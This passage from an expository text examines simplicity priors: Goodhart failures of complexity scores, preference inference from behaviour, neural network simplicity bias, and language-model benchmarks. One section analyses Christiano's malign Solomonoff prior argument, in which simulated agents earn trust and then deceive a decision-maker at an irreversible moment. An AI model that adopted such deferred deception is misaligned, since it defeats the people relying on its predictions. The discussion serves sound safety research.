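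*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The paper is about measures in general and mentions simplicity only in passing, when it attributes some errors in machine learning to "overly parsimonious models". The applications in the last column of the table therefore extend its scheme and don't come from the paper.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong in general | With a simplicity score |
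|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best scores are partly luck | The hypothesis with the lowest score is usually one that the score flatters |
| Extremal | Measure and goal go together in ordinary cases but not at extreme scores | The very shortest hypotheses differ in kind from those people normally compare |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing what made it a good sign | A system adds a short word for its favourite hypothesis to its own language |
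| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | An advocate words a theory so that it looks simple |

### Selecting for error

Suppose a program estimates the complexity of many hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Their true complexities average 100 bits with a standard deviation of 10, and the program's errors, which are independent of the true complexities, also have a standard deviation of 10. Both follow a bell curve. The lowest of 1,000 estimates will then be about 54 bits, but the true complexity of that hypothesis will be about 77 bits, so half of its apparent advantage over the average hypothesis is error.

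The variances of true complexity and error add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1 bits. The lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, which is 46 bits here. True complexity and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of the 46 bits.

| Candidates | Lowest score | True complexity of that hypothesis | True complexity of the simplest candidate |
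|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 89 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 54 | 77 | 68 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 | 66 | 51 |

The gap between the chosen hypothesis's score and its true simplicity grows from 11 bits to 34 as the search widens. But the wider search still finds a simpler hypothesis, so the harm here is mostly overconfidence. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure.

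Picking the lowest score can also lead to a bad choice when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the average is 100 bits, hypothesis A scores 60 with an error of about 5, and B scores 55 with an error of about 20. A system that takes the lowest score picks B. But the best estimate of true complexity is 68 bits for A and 91 for B, because the less reliable a score is, the closer the estimate should stay to the average.

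Real estimates of complexity are unreliable in this way. A program can only report the shortest description it has found, which overstates the true value more for some hypotheses than for others, as with Feldman's formulas. A hard search therefore favours hypotheses whose short descriptions are easy to find. Even with exact values of K, a second gap of the same kind would remain, because simplicity is an imperfect sign of truth.

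### Extreme scores and changed languages

A harder search can give a worse result when errors don't follow a bell curve. Suppose a bug in the program gives one hypothesis in 10,000 a score of 10 bits, whatever its true complexity. A search of 1,000 candidates will probably miss the bug and find a hypothesis of about 77 bits. A search of a million will include about 100 hypotheses with the bug, and one of them will almost certainly win. Its true complexity will average 100 bits, no better than a random pick. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for.

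Their remark about parsimonious models concerns a different extremal failure, in which a simple hypothesis fits well only where people have collected data. Suppose d bags of fertiliser add 10d − d² sacks to a harvest, and a farmer has tried at most half a bag. For half a bag, the simpler rule 10d predicts 5 extra sacks, close to the true figure of 4.75. If he uses the simpler rule to maximise his harvest, he will use as much fertiliser as he can afford. With ten bags, the rule predicts 100 extra sacks, but he gets none.

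In the causal cases, someone lowers the score directly. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. A system that can add words to its own language could similarly shorten a description by giving the hypothesis it favours a short name, like "Fnord!", and leaving out the definition. In a subtler case, a journal limits every theory to one page. Understanding a subject well tends to make theories both shorter and more accurate, but the page limit shortens them without improving anyone's understanding.

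Optimising a measure doesn't always make things worse. Neth discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the measure covers only some of the things that matter. Suppose we value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If we can measure only happiness, and we maximise it, we end up with x = 4.25 and y = 0. The total of 4.25 is worse than if we had started at x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but slightly better than if we had started at x = y = 2, with a total of 4. The theorem behind the example is that, under limited resources, maximising the measure drives everything it leaves out to its lowest possible value. How much that matters depends on how low that value is and how good things were to begin with.

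Description length doesn't measure things such as how long a program takes to run, whether people can understand it, or whether its parts correspond to anything real. A hard enough search will sacrifice any of these if doing so saves bits. Running time and the meaning of a hypothesis's parts are central to the two best-known arguments that simplicity priors can go badly wrong.

### What does Ann want?

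Suppose a machine watches Ann to find out what she wants and help her get it. Ann says she wants to lose weight, but she eats cake every evening. Most people would conclude that she wants to be healthy and has a weak will. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity prior would not lead the machine to this conclusion, however long it watched.

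They make the machine's task easier by assuming that it already knows Ann's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. It only has to split the policy into two parts. The *reward* represents what she wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. The *planner*, which includes her biases and mistakes, turns those wants into actions. A split is compatible with her behaviour if the planner, given the reward, produces her policy.

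Far too many splits into a planner and a reward fit Ann's behaviour, because any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces her policy anyway. The machine therefore can't rule out any reward by watching her. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the machine then does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half that of the worst possible mistake.

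A simplicity prior is the usual remedy for this sort of problem, but several absurd splits are also very short:

| Split | What Ann wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Mainly to be healthy | Fairly sensibly, but with a weak will in the evening |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows her policy regardless |
| Greedy | At each moment, exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Anti-greedy | At each moment, anything except what she does | As badly as possible |
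| Negated | The opposite of the reasonable reward | By pursuing the opposite of what she wants |

The proof that the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy splits are short goes as follows.

1. Take the simplest compatible split, whatever it is, and call its length n bits.
2. Run its planner on its reward. The output is Ann's policy.
3. Add a few instructions that build an absurd split from the policy. For the indifferent split, these instructions are "follow this policy whatever the reward" and "set every reward to zero".
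4. If the added instructions take c bits, the absurd split takes at most n + c bits, and by assumption no compatible split takes fewer than n.

The negated split needs even less work. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged because the two reversals cancel, like two minus signs. Its length is therefore within c bits of the reasonable split's, but a machine that adopted it would try to make Ann ill.

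Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but don't prove, that the reasonable split is longer than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments. A reasonable split has to specify precisely how biased Ann is in every situation, while in the absurd splits the size of her mistakes is the same everywhere. Real biases do seem to vary between situations. For example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and seem to affect it more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about whether their own choices were rational. A particular split therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way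 to work out from people's behaviour what they want, without success.

Suppose the conjecture is right, and an absurd split takes 100 bits more than the policy while the reasonable one takes 10,000 more. Under the prior 2⁻ᴷ, the absurd split is then 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the reasonable one. Watching Ann can't change this ratio, because both splits predict the same behaviour.

### Does the argument prove too much?

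A critic can apply the same construction to physics. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. One absurd split puts the entire history in the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Another starts with an empty universe and has laws that list everything that happens. By the same proof, both are within a constant of the simplest split in complexity. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't help physicists find the laws.

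The critic can add that the informal arguments show only that the reasonable split is complex. It could still be the shortest way to produce Ann's policy if her brain contains something like a set of wants and a flawed planner. The absurd splits would then be slightly longer, because the shortest way to write them would be to state the reasonable split and add instructions. The reasonable split contains more information than the policy, but it could still be part of the shortest program for the policy, because the shortest program for an object often contains information that can't be inferred from the object. For example, a program that prints a billion digits of π uses one particular formula, but nobody could tell which one from the digits.

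This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't settle which split is shortest. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the reasonable split also has to yield a huge table of Ann's biases, which must take extra bits unless the table can be calculated simply from her policy. Nobody has found a simple way to do this or proved that none exists.

The reply is much weaker against the negated split. Even if the reasonable split is the shortest, the negated one is at most c bits longer. If c is ten, the prior favours the right reward by at most about 1,000 to 1, and no later observation can increase these odds. If the reasonable split isn't the shortest, the negated one might be shorter than it.

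The comparison with physics also fails when someone acts on the result. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, choosing between them makes no practical difference. But two splits that predict the same behaviour can tell a helpful machine to do opposite things. This makes the case a good example of extremal failure. In ordinary comparisons, such as between "she likes cake" and "she likes cake except on Tuesdays", the shorter hypothesis is usually more sensible. But an unrestricted search also includes hypotheses that reproduce the behaviour without describing wants in any useful sense.

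Mindermann and Armstrong acknowledge that the result depends on the language. In a language that writes the reasonable split as a single 0, that split is the simplest. They therefore limit their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward or picking the action with the highest number. Any ordinary programming language meets this requirement. A language in which the reasonable split is easily the simplest would need built-in judgements about what people want, and those judgements, rather than simplicity, would determine the choice.

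Mindermann and Armstrong call such judgements normative assumptions. They think people must share some of them, since people constantly infer what others want and often agree. That would also explain why "she wants to be healthy but has a weak will" sounds simple. Like "Thor was angry", it is a short hypothesis for a listener who already has a working model of other minds.

### Agents inside short programs

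In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the Solomonoff prior may give a lot of weight to programs containing intelligent agents, who would manipulate the prior's predictions for their own purposes. His argument is theoretical and concerns an ideal that cannot be computed, but it is the most detailed account of how a search for short hypotheses could lead to adversarial failure.

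Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, introduces the argument with a joke programming language in which programmers must type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. The language has a command that runs any quoted text as a normal program in Python, an ordinary programming language. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to type out that one command and put normal Python in the quotation marks. If the joke language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass them. In the same way, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type next might take a detour through a different universe:

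1. A very short program can simulate a universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading the output take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes plausible.
2. Intelligent agents evolve in some of these universes and gradually gain control of them.
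3. The agents discover that their universe follows simple laws. They infer that it has considerable weight in the Solomonoff prior, and that someone in another universe might be using this prior to make decisions.
4. They simulate other universes to find such people, and arrange for the output of their own universe to match what those people observe.
5. After a long run of correct predictions, they produce a false one that leads someone to make the decision they want.

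Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later starts to deceive need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. The program contains only simple laws and a starting pattern, and the agents who eventually evolve decide for themselves when to deceive. This might take an unimaginable number of steps, but running time does not affect a program's weight in the Solomonoff prior.

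The convergence theorem doesn't rule this out. For the 100-bit source considered earlier, it allows 34 predictions that give the actual next bit a probability of zero, and these could come at any time. The agents need only one such mistake, on an important decision that nobody can reverse. If people could always learn from a bad decision and recover, the agents' program would lose its weight after the first deception.

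### Would the agents' program be short enough?

The agents' program has to compete with a direct one, which states the laws of our universe and where to find the observer's camera. The agents have to guess whose observations to imitate, and a low chance of picking ours counts against their program just as extra length would. If they favour simple universes, as the prior does, this penalty is about as many bits as it takes to state our laws. Their program also has to specify their own universe, so it can beat the direct one only if it saves more bits on finding the camera than their universe takes to specify.

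Xu suggests two ways the agents can save bits. They can ignore everyone whose reference machine makes the agents' universe complex, which he thinks leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion. They can also concentrate on important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, which is less than his lowest estimate of the complexity of the agents' universe, 80 bits.

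The remaining savings would have to come from specifying the camera's location. The direct program must pick out one place in an entire universe, whereas the agents only consider places where someone makes decisions. If one place in 10³⁰ qualifies, this saves another 100 bits. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, likewise reduces the question to whether specifying the agents' physics takes more bits than pointing to a particular observer, and finds the answer unclear. These figures are guesses, and each bit changes the odds by a factor of two, so the calculation can't settle whether the agents or the direct program has the advantage.

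Wyeth also lists what the argument requires. The agents' universe must be computable and simple, and intelligent life must evolve there fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take many bits. The agents must have enormous computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. If several civilisations have the same idea, they may need to coordinate. Our universe must also be computable, and preferably simple. The people who use the prior must be able to reason about the agents, at least approximately. Each of these conditions may be true, but the argument needs nearly all of them.

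One objection is that the agents can't observe which part of their universe, if any, produces the output, because the program's instructions for writing its output have no effect on the universe it simulates. For every program that writes a 1 when a certain cell is alive, an equally short one writes a 0 instead. Defenders reply that the agents can send their predictions through many likely places at once, and that very few would need to work, because only a tiny fraction of the programs that simulate our universe read out one particular camera. But this reply assumes that the agents would put great effort into a plan without ever learning whether it had any effect.

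*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different problem. The agents live inside a computable program, so they can't compute the Solomonoff prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can only simulate people who use a practical approximation, which would favour programs that run quickly. A program that has to simulate a whole universe before it makes its first useful prediction would get very little weight. The agents therefore can't influence the practical versions, which they understand, and can't work out what influence they want over the exact prior, which they can influence. One commenter replied that exact simulation may be unnecessary, since an expert who advises a government can guess how it decides whom to trust, and exploit this, without simulating it. It is an open question whether such rough knowledge would be enough here, and most presentations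 of the argument don't address it.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2025) examine six arguments, including Christiano's, that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. They conclude that all six are flawed. Their conclusion is about systems that learn to imitate people, so it doesn't by itself show that the agents would have little weight in the Solomonoff prior.

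Wyeth used to be more sceptical of the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. He changed his mind because the Solomonoff prior doesn't treat the predictor as part of the world. It therefore assigns a low probability to receiving data from a robot's camera rather than from the middle of a star, and a universe whose inhabitants care about decision-makers would explain why the data comes from the camera. He compares this reasoning to an argument for intelligent design, in which someone concludes that a thinking being must have made him because it is so unlikely that he would be a thinking being rather than a rock. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

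Others think the problem extends beyond the Solomonoff prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, calls that part of the argument "not particularly load-bearing". A review posted under Xu's essay lists three conditions as sufficient: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out which universes might contain simulators. On this view, a computable system could conclude that it is in a simulation and act to please whoever runs it. That seems possible, but the danger would then come from the system's own speculation, and we could no longer use the bit counts for short programs to estimate its likelihood.

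### One hidden cause for everything

People can also go wrong by looking for the simplest explanation of everything at once. Someone might conclude that one secret group caused a factory fire, an election result, a food shortage and a dozen other events. The experiments on alien diseases didn't test beliefs like this, but their results suggest why such a theory might feel simple. The theory has one unexplained cause, while the ordinary explanations have a different one for each event, and people's choices in the diamond case followed the number of unexplained causes.

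Description length gives a different answer. Suppose there are 20 events, and their ordinary causes are common enough to take 5 bits each, or 100 bits in total. If naming the group and its aims takes 30 bits, and explaining how it brought about each event takes another 8, the total is 190 bits. The group is a single cause, but like Heinlein's witch, it doesn't shorten the rest of the description.

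The theory also requires many things not to have happened. Suppose the group has 1,000 members, each with a 1% chance of talking in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that nobody talks that year is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so each year of silence adds more than 14 bits. People may overlook the absent leaks just as they overlooked the absent faults in the museum's clocks. Believers can explain the silence by adding threats and bribes, but each addition makes the theory longer or compatible with even more outcomes.

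Conspiracies do occur, and a single hidden cause is sometimes the shortest explanation. If four companies raise their prices by the same amount on the same day, month after month, a secret agreement explains all these coincidences. It also predicts the next price rise and rules out most other patterns. The sweeping theory lacks this advantage, because knowing that the group exists doesn't help a listener predict the next fire or election.

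Hard selection can happen without anyone intending it. If 1,000 rumours circulate and people mostly repeat those that are easiest to understand and remember, the few that spread widely will be unusually easy to process, but not necessarily more accurate than the rest. Someone who hears only these few may mistake ease of processing for simplicity and treat it as a sign of truth. People who profit from a rumour can strengthen the effect by removing whatever makes it hard to repeat, including details that would let someone check it.

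## Which hypotheses do neural networks and language models favour?

Engineers choose a neural network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, but they do not write down a prior for it. A training method then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, until its outputs match the training examples. An enormous number of rules usually match the examples equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers have to measure this bias by experiment, as psychologists do with people.

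### Counting what random networks compute

Researchers usually test which rules a network favours by setting its parameters at random many times and working out which rule it computes each time. They treat the share of random networks that compute a rule as that rule's prior probability. This resembles the Solomonoff prior, with random parameters in place of random program bits.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so a rule can be written as a string of 128 bits that lists its answers in order, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such rules. (With three inputs the strings have eight bits, and "copy the first input" is 00001111.) A rule's frequency among random networks fell roughly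 exponentially as the complexity of its string increased. It also fell with the length of the rule's shortest logical formula, the measure Feldman used for human learners.

This didn't show that the bias makes networks predict well. Nobody could change the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using a type of network whose bias weakens when the random parameters have a wider spread. They drew 100 million random settings of the parameters for networks with ten layers of 40 units. They estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which breaks a string into pieces and gives a lower score the more the pieces repeat earlier ones.

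They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit the training examples, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance. The strongly biased networks made significantly fewer errors than the weakly biased ones when the true rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

The strength of the bias matters because complex rules far outnumber simple ones. About 2ᴷ rules have complexity K. If each has probability 2⁻ᴷ, every level of complexity has about the same total probability, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found for the strongly biased networks. If each has probability 2^(−K/2) instead, the 100-bit rules as a group are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as probable as the 50-bit rules. In the most weakly biased networks, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as probable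 as the average rule, but there are so many complex rules that a random network nearly always computed one.

Mingard and colleagues checked whether the prior, which they had measured by random sampling, could also predict the results of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior by the chance that the best-fitting rules at that level would match all the examples. The result predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' rules would be, so in this small system the bias seems to come mainly from the architecture and the spread of the initial parameters. For large models such as GPT-4, they expect training to add other important biases. They also found that a wider spread of initial parameters led to more errors on photographs and handwritten digits, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

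In the dot-cloud study, networks penalised flexibility only when training rewarded them for doing so. This finding doesn't contradict these results, because long training can outweigh almost any prior.

### Does the bias resemble Kolmogorov complexity?

Mingard and colleagues relate their exponential decline to the 2⁻ᴷ of algorithmic information theory. The title of *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly equates K with the smallest overall size of a network's parameters. In *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) make a related claim about networks whose parameters can take only two values.

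As Mingard and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments compare networks with practical measures of compressibility, not with K itself. A Lempel-Ziv measure detects repetition but misses other patterns, such as the digits of π. The strings are also too short for K to mean much, because changing the reference machine could shift it by more than 128 bits.

The exponential relation also sets only an upper limit on a rule's probability, so complex rules must be rare, but simple rules may be rare too. In addition, 100 million samples provide little information about rules with probabilities far below one in 100 million, which include nearly all of the 3 × 10³⁸ possible rules.

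*Parity* rules are a good test of the resemblance because they have short programs but are hard to learn. A parity rule answers "yes" if an odd number of certain inputs are 1. For three inputs, its string is 01101001. The rule is hard to learn when the relevant inputs are hidden among many others, because a learner who has identified all but one of them still can't predict the answer better than chance. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares ordinary networks with transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on such rules. Its results for a fixed training budget agree with the earlier evidence of a simplicity bias. It also describes research from the same year in which transformers' bias was so extreme that they failed to learn some specially constructed noisy data.

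The bias also depends on the architecture. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that a network with random settings usually computes a function of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. They later designed networks with special units that favour complex functions instead. Yu, Maddix and colleagues found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) that forecasting models that read time series in longer pieces tend to learn slow waves better than rapid ones.

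The Solomonoff prior also ignores running time, whereas a ten-layer network performs the same limited number of steps for every input. Christiano's argument about agents inside short programs depends on very long running times, so it doesn't apply directly to such a network, even if the network strongly favours compressible rules.

### Program length, parameters and people

Discussions of simplicity in AI often mix up three measures. The first is the length of the program we would get by rewriting what a network does in an ordinary programming language. The second, which Carlsmith distinguishes from the first and calls *parameter simplicity*, is roughly how few of its parameters the network uses to do it. The third is how simple the network's rule seems to people, which need not agree with either of the others. The examples in the table are illustrations, not measurements.

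| Rule | Shortest program | Cost in a network's parameters | For people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give digits 1,001 to 2,000 of π | Short | High, if the network has too few steps to calculate them and must store them | No visible pattern |
| Say whether a picture shows a cat | Long, as far as anyone knows | Low, if the network already recognises cats | Simple |
| Say whether an odd number of 50 lights are on | Short | Moderate, but hard to find by training | Easy to state, hard to discover |

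Carlsmith thinks training may well favour parameter simplicity, because a network that does one task with fewer parameters can use the rest to improve its performance on other tasks. This argument concerns incentives during training, whereas random sampling measures a bias that exists before training starts. He admits that it isn't clear how to measure parameter simplicity. Counting a network's parameters isn't enough, because many of them contribute to several tasks at once.

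He roughly estimates how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept. If a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. Using the concept again should take far fewer. If the model had 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one of them, so a new rule that refers to honesty might need only about 50 more parameters, at one parameter per bit.

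Here the listener in K(h | listener) is a trained network. "Thor was angry" may take few extra parameters in a language model, because the model has already learned much about anger from text. So even if random networks favour compressible rules, a trained language model could easily represent hypotheses about minds, as people do.

### Simple rules in a prompt

Language models can pick up a rule from a few examples in a prompt, without any change to their parameters. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) reports a test of this on GPT-4, using labelled strings of bits. Under the simple rule, the label was the first bit, and under the complex rule, it was the majority value of three particular bits. GPT-4 usually labelled new strings by the simple rule when the examples fitted both, but switched to the complex rule when they fitted only that one. Because the one-bit rule is simpler on all three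 measures, the test cannot show which of them the model's preference follows.

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) used a wider range of rules. Each prompt gave 20 examples of how to use an invented word, "bnik", and the model then had to classify a new case. For instance, if Alice has 3 of 10 apples, she does not have "bnik of the apples", but if she has 10 of 15, she does. The researchers scored each meaning by the number of operations in its shortest formula, so "less than 5" scores 1 and "between 5 and 10" scores 3. As the score rose from 1 to 5, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B and from 83% to 66% for the smaller Gemma 2 9B.

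Wang and colleagues compare this with Feldman's results for people, although they tested no people themselves. They also cite a 2022 study by Carcassi and Szymanik, in which rules with longer formulas were harder to learn even for networks trained without any text. The similarity between the models and people therefore doesn't show that the models learned their bias from human text.

### Do language models find the simplest explanation?

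Choosing a label is easier than inventing an explanation. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether language models can produce the simplest explanation that fits a set of observations. They generate each problem in four steps:

1. A program builds a tree of invented categories, such as "every sarper is a dalpist", and gives the categories members and properties.
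2. It hides some of these facts. The hidden facts are the hypotheses that the model should find.
3. It generates observations that the hidden facts explain.
4. It turns the remaining facts and the observations into English sentences, which GPT-4o then rewrites in more natural language.

In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that all dalpists are rainy. Another possible answer is that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. This also explains all three observations, so it counts towards *weak accuracy*, but not towards *strong accuracy*, which requires the simplest explanation.

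Sun and Saparov also score how economical an answer is. They count how often each hypothesis helps to explain an observation, average the counts over the hypotheses in the answer, and divide by the same average for the simplest explanation. The simplest explanation here, "All dalpists are rainy", explains three observations, so its average is 3. Each of the three hypotheses in the longer answer explains one, so their average is 1 and the answer scores 1/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores 0.

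The current version of the paper tests seven models: GPT-5.4, o3, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. With a single hidden fact and a tree of height 1, both weak and strong accuracy were above 80%. Problems with several hidden facts were much harder. Raising the tree's height from 1 to 2 increased the average number of hidden facts only from 3 to 3.5, but accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for most models. At height 4, a typical problem has 47 stated facts, 20 observations and six or seven hidden facts. In the basic test without worked examples, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but hardly ever in the simplest way.

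GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B, but they too found a working explanation much more often than the simplest one. Common mistakes included reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats"), adding rules that a broader one already covered, and repeating an observation as its own explanation. Worked examples of the same height improved strong accuracy on the taller trees. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on such problems raised its strong accuracy by 11 points at height 1 but only 1.5 at height 4.

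Some of these failures may come from the difficulty of keeping track of 47 facts rather than from a weak preference for simplicity. In the prompts they print, Sun and Saparov also ask for hypotheses that explain all the observations, but not for as few hypotheses as possible. The simplest answer claims more than the longer one, since "All dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, although nobody has observed a gergit. A cautious reasoner might hesitate to make that claim, but would get no credit for caution under this scoring.

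Sun and Saparov conclude that current models don't match "human-level parsimony", but they didn't ask any people to solve the problems. Instead, three people with graduate degrees chose the best of three candidate explanations for each of 100 problems, with instructions to prefer concise ones. The economy score agreed with the majority's choice 79% of the time. Picking by length agreed only 51% of the time, so even these people usually didn't judge concision by the number of words. This supports the score as a measure of which explanations people approve of, but it doesn't show which ones they would have come up with themselves.

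For newer models, there is better evidence on correctness than on simplicity. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 27 sets of problems that involve finding or choosing an explanation, and scored whether the explanation was right. In one task, the models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six batches and named a suspect after each. The models rarely changed their first answer. Keeping an early answer could also make explanations less simple, because the simplest account of the first few observations often isn't part of the simplest account of all the observations.

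### Do models trained on human text judge as people do?

Psychologists can directly test which hypotheses learners favour with the *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. One blicket is enough under an either-or rule, while a joint rule requires two or more at once. Adults find joint rules harder to discover. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Richards, Gopnik and Precup (2026) let adults and language models choose which objects to try. Choosing the objects themselves made adults much better at joint rules, although they still needed more tests than for either-or rules. Some of the best models identified the rules almost as accurately as people, but many of them explored less efficiently, and they had a similar gap between the two kinds of rule.

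Formula length doesn't explain this gap, since "A or B" is as long as "A and B", and people in Piantadosi and colleagues' experiment even found "and" easier. People may instead expect causes to work on their own, and language models could have absorbed this expectation from human writing. This idea gets some support from a 2025 finding, described in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), that language-model agents favour either-or rules as adults do, whereas young children don't.

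Another possible explanation is that joint rules take more work to find for any learner that starts with single objects, because ten objects form 45 pairs. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by comparing models trained on different text, or by giving people and models problems in which both kinds of rule require the same number of tests.

### Human-simple rules in the ARC puzzles

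The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas that people seem to have from early in life, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. A typical rule is to shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots. A person can state this rule in one short sentence, but a program also needs definitions of "object", "shrink" and "scattered", so rules that combine human concepts in simple ways need not be short programs on an arbitrary machine.

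Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, compared the rules that people and models give for 480 easier puzzles of this kind. The models received each grid as a table of numbers, with a number for each colour. On this version, o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, while people who saw pictures solved 73.0%. But the models' rules expressed the intended idea considerably less often than people's did. (The human rules came from an earlier study, which had collected them only for puzzles that people solved.)

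In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The two rules are probably about equally long as programs, since each finds the shapes, sorts them and deletes two. People wouldn't think of Gemini's rule because they don't see colours as having a numerical order. In another puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest values, sorting them and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. Here the intended rule is the shorter program, so a preference for short programs can't explain Claude's choice.

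Performance also depended heavily on how the models received the puzzles. At the same reasoning setting, o3 solved only 5.6% of them when it received pictures and had no programming tools. Many of the rules that models gave for pictures expressed the intended idea, even when the models couldn't produce the right grid.

Liao and Gu (2025) tried to solve ARC by compression alone in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. Their solver, CompressARC, starts with random parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including an answer for the missing grid, and uses that answer. Searching all programs would take far too long, so CompressARC considers only programs that contain a small neural network, an input for it, and corrections to its output. It gradually adjusts the network and its input to reduce the total number of bits needed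 for the input and the corrections. The missing grid needs no corrections, because any answer is allowed there.

CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and takes about 20 minutes per puzzle, solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. A standard image-processing network that also learned only from the puzzle it was solving got 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles right, while people average 64%. The competition report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls CompressARC's result "remarkable" for such a small network.

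The result is good evidence that minimum description length can guide learning from very little data, but not that compression can do so without human assumptions. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. They also gave it operations suited to the puzzles, such as shifting a pattern by one square, and used the training puzzles to improve the design. In effect, they built a reference machine on which many rules that people find simple have short descriptions. This design probably explains much of the gap between 0.75% and 20%, though the two solvers also learn differently.

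Large models have since nearly solved the original puzzles. GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all score 98.5% on them, according to results up to 20 November 2026 from ARC Prize, which runs the competition. They score between 93.8% and 95.8% on a harder second version, and between 97.7% and 100% on a third, in which the solver has to explore unfamiliar environments. Scores on the third version can depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, but 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning.

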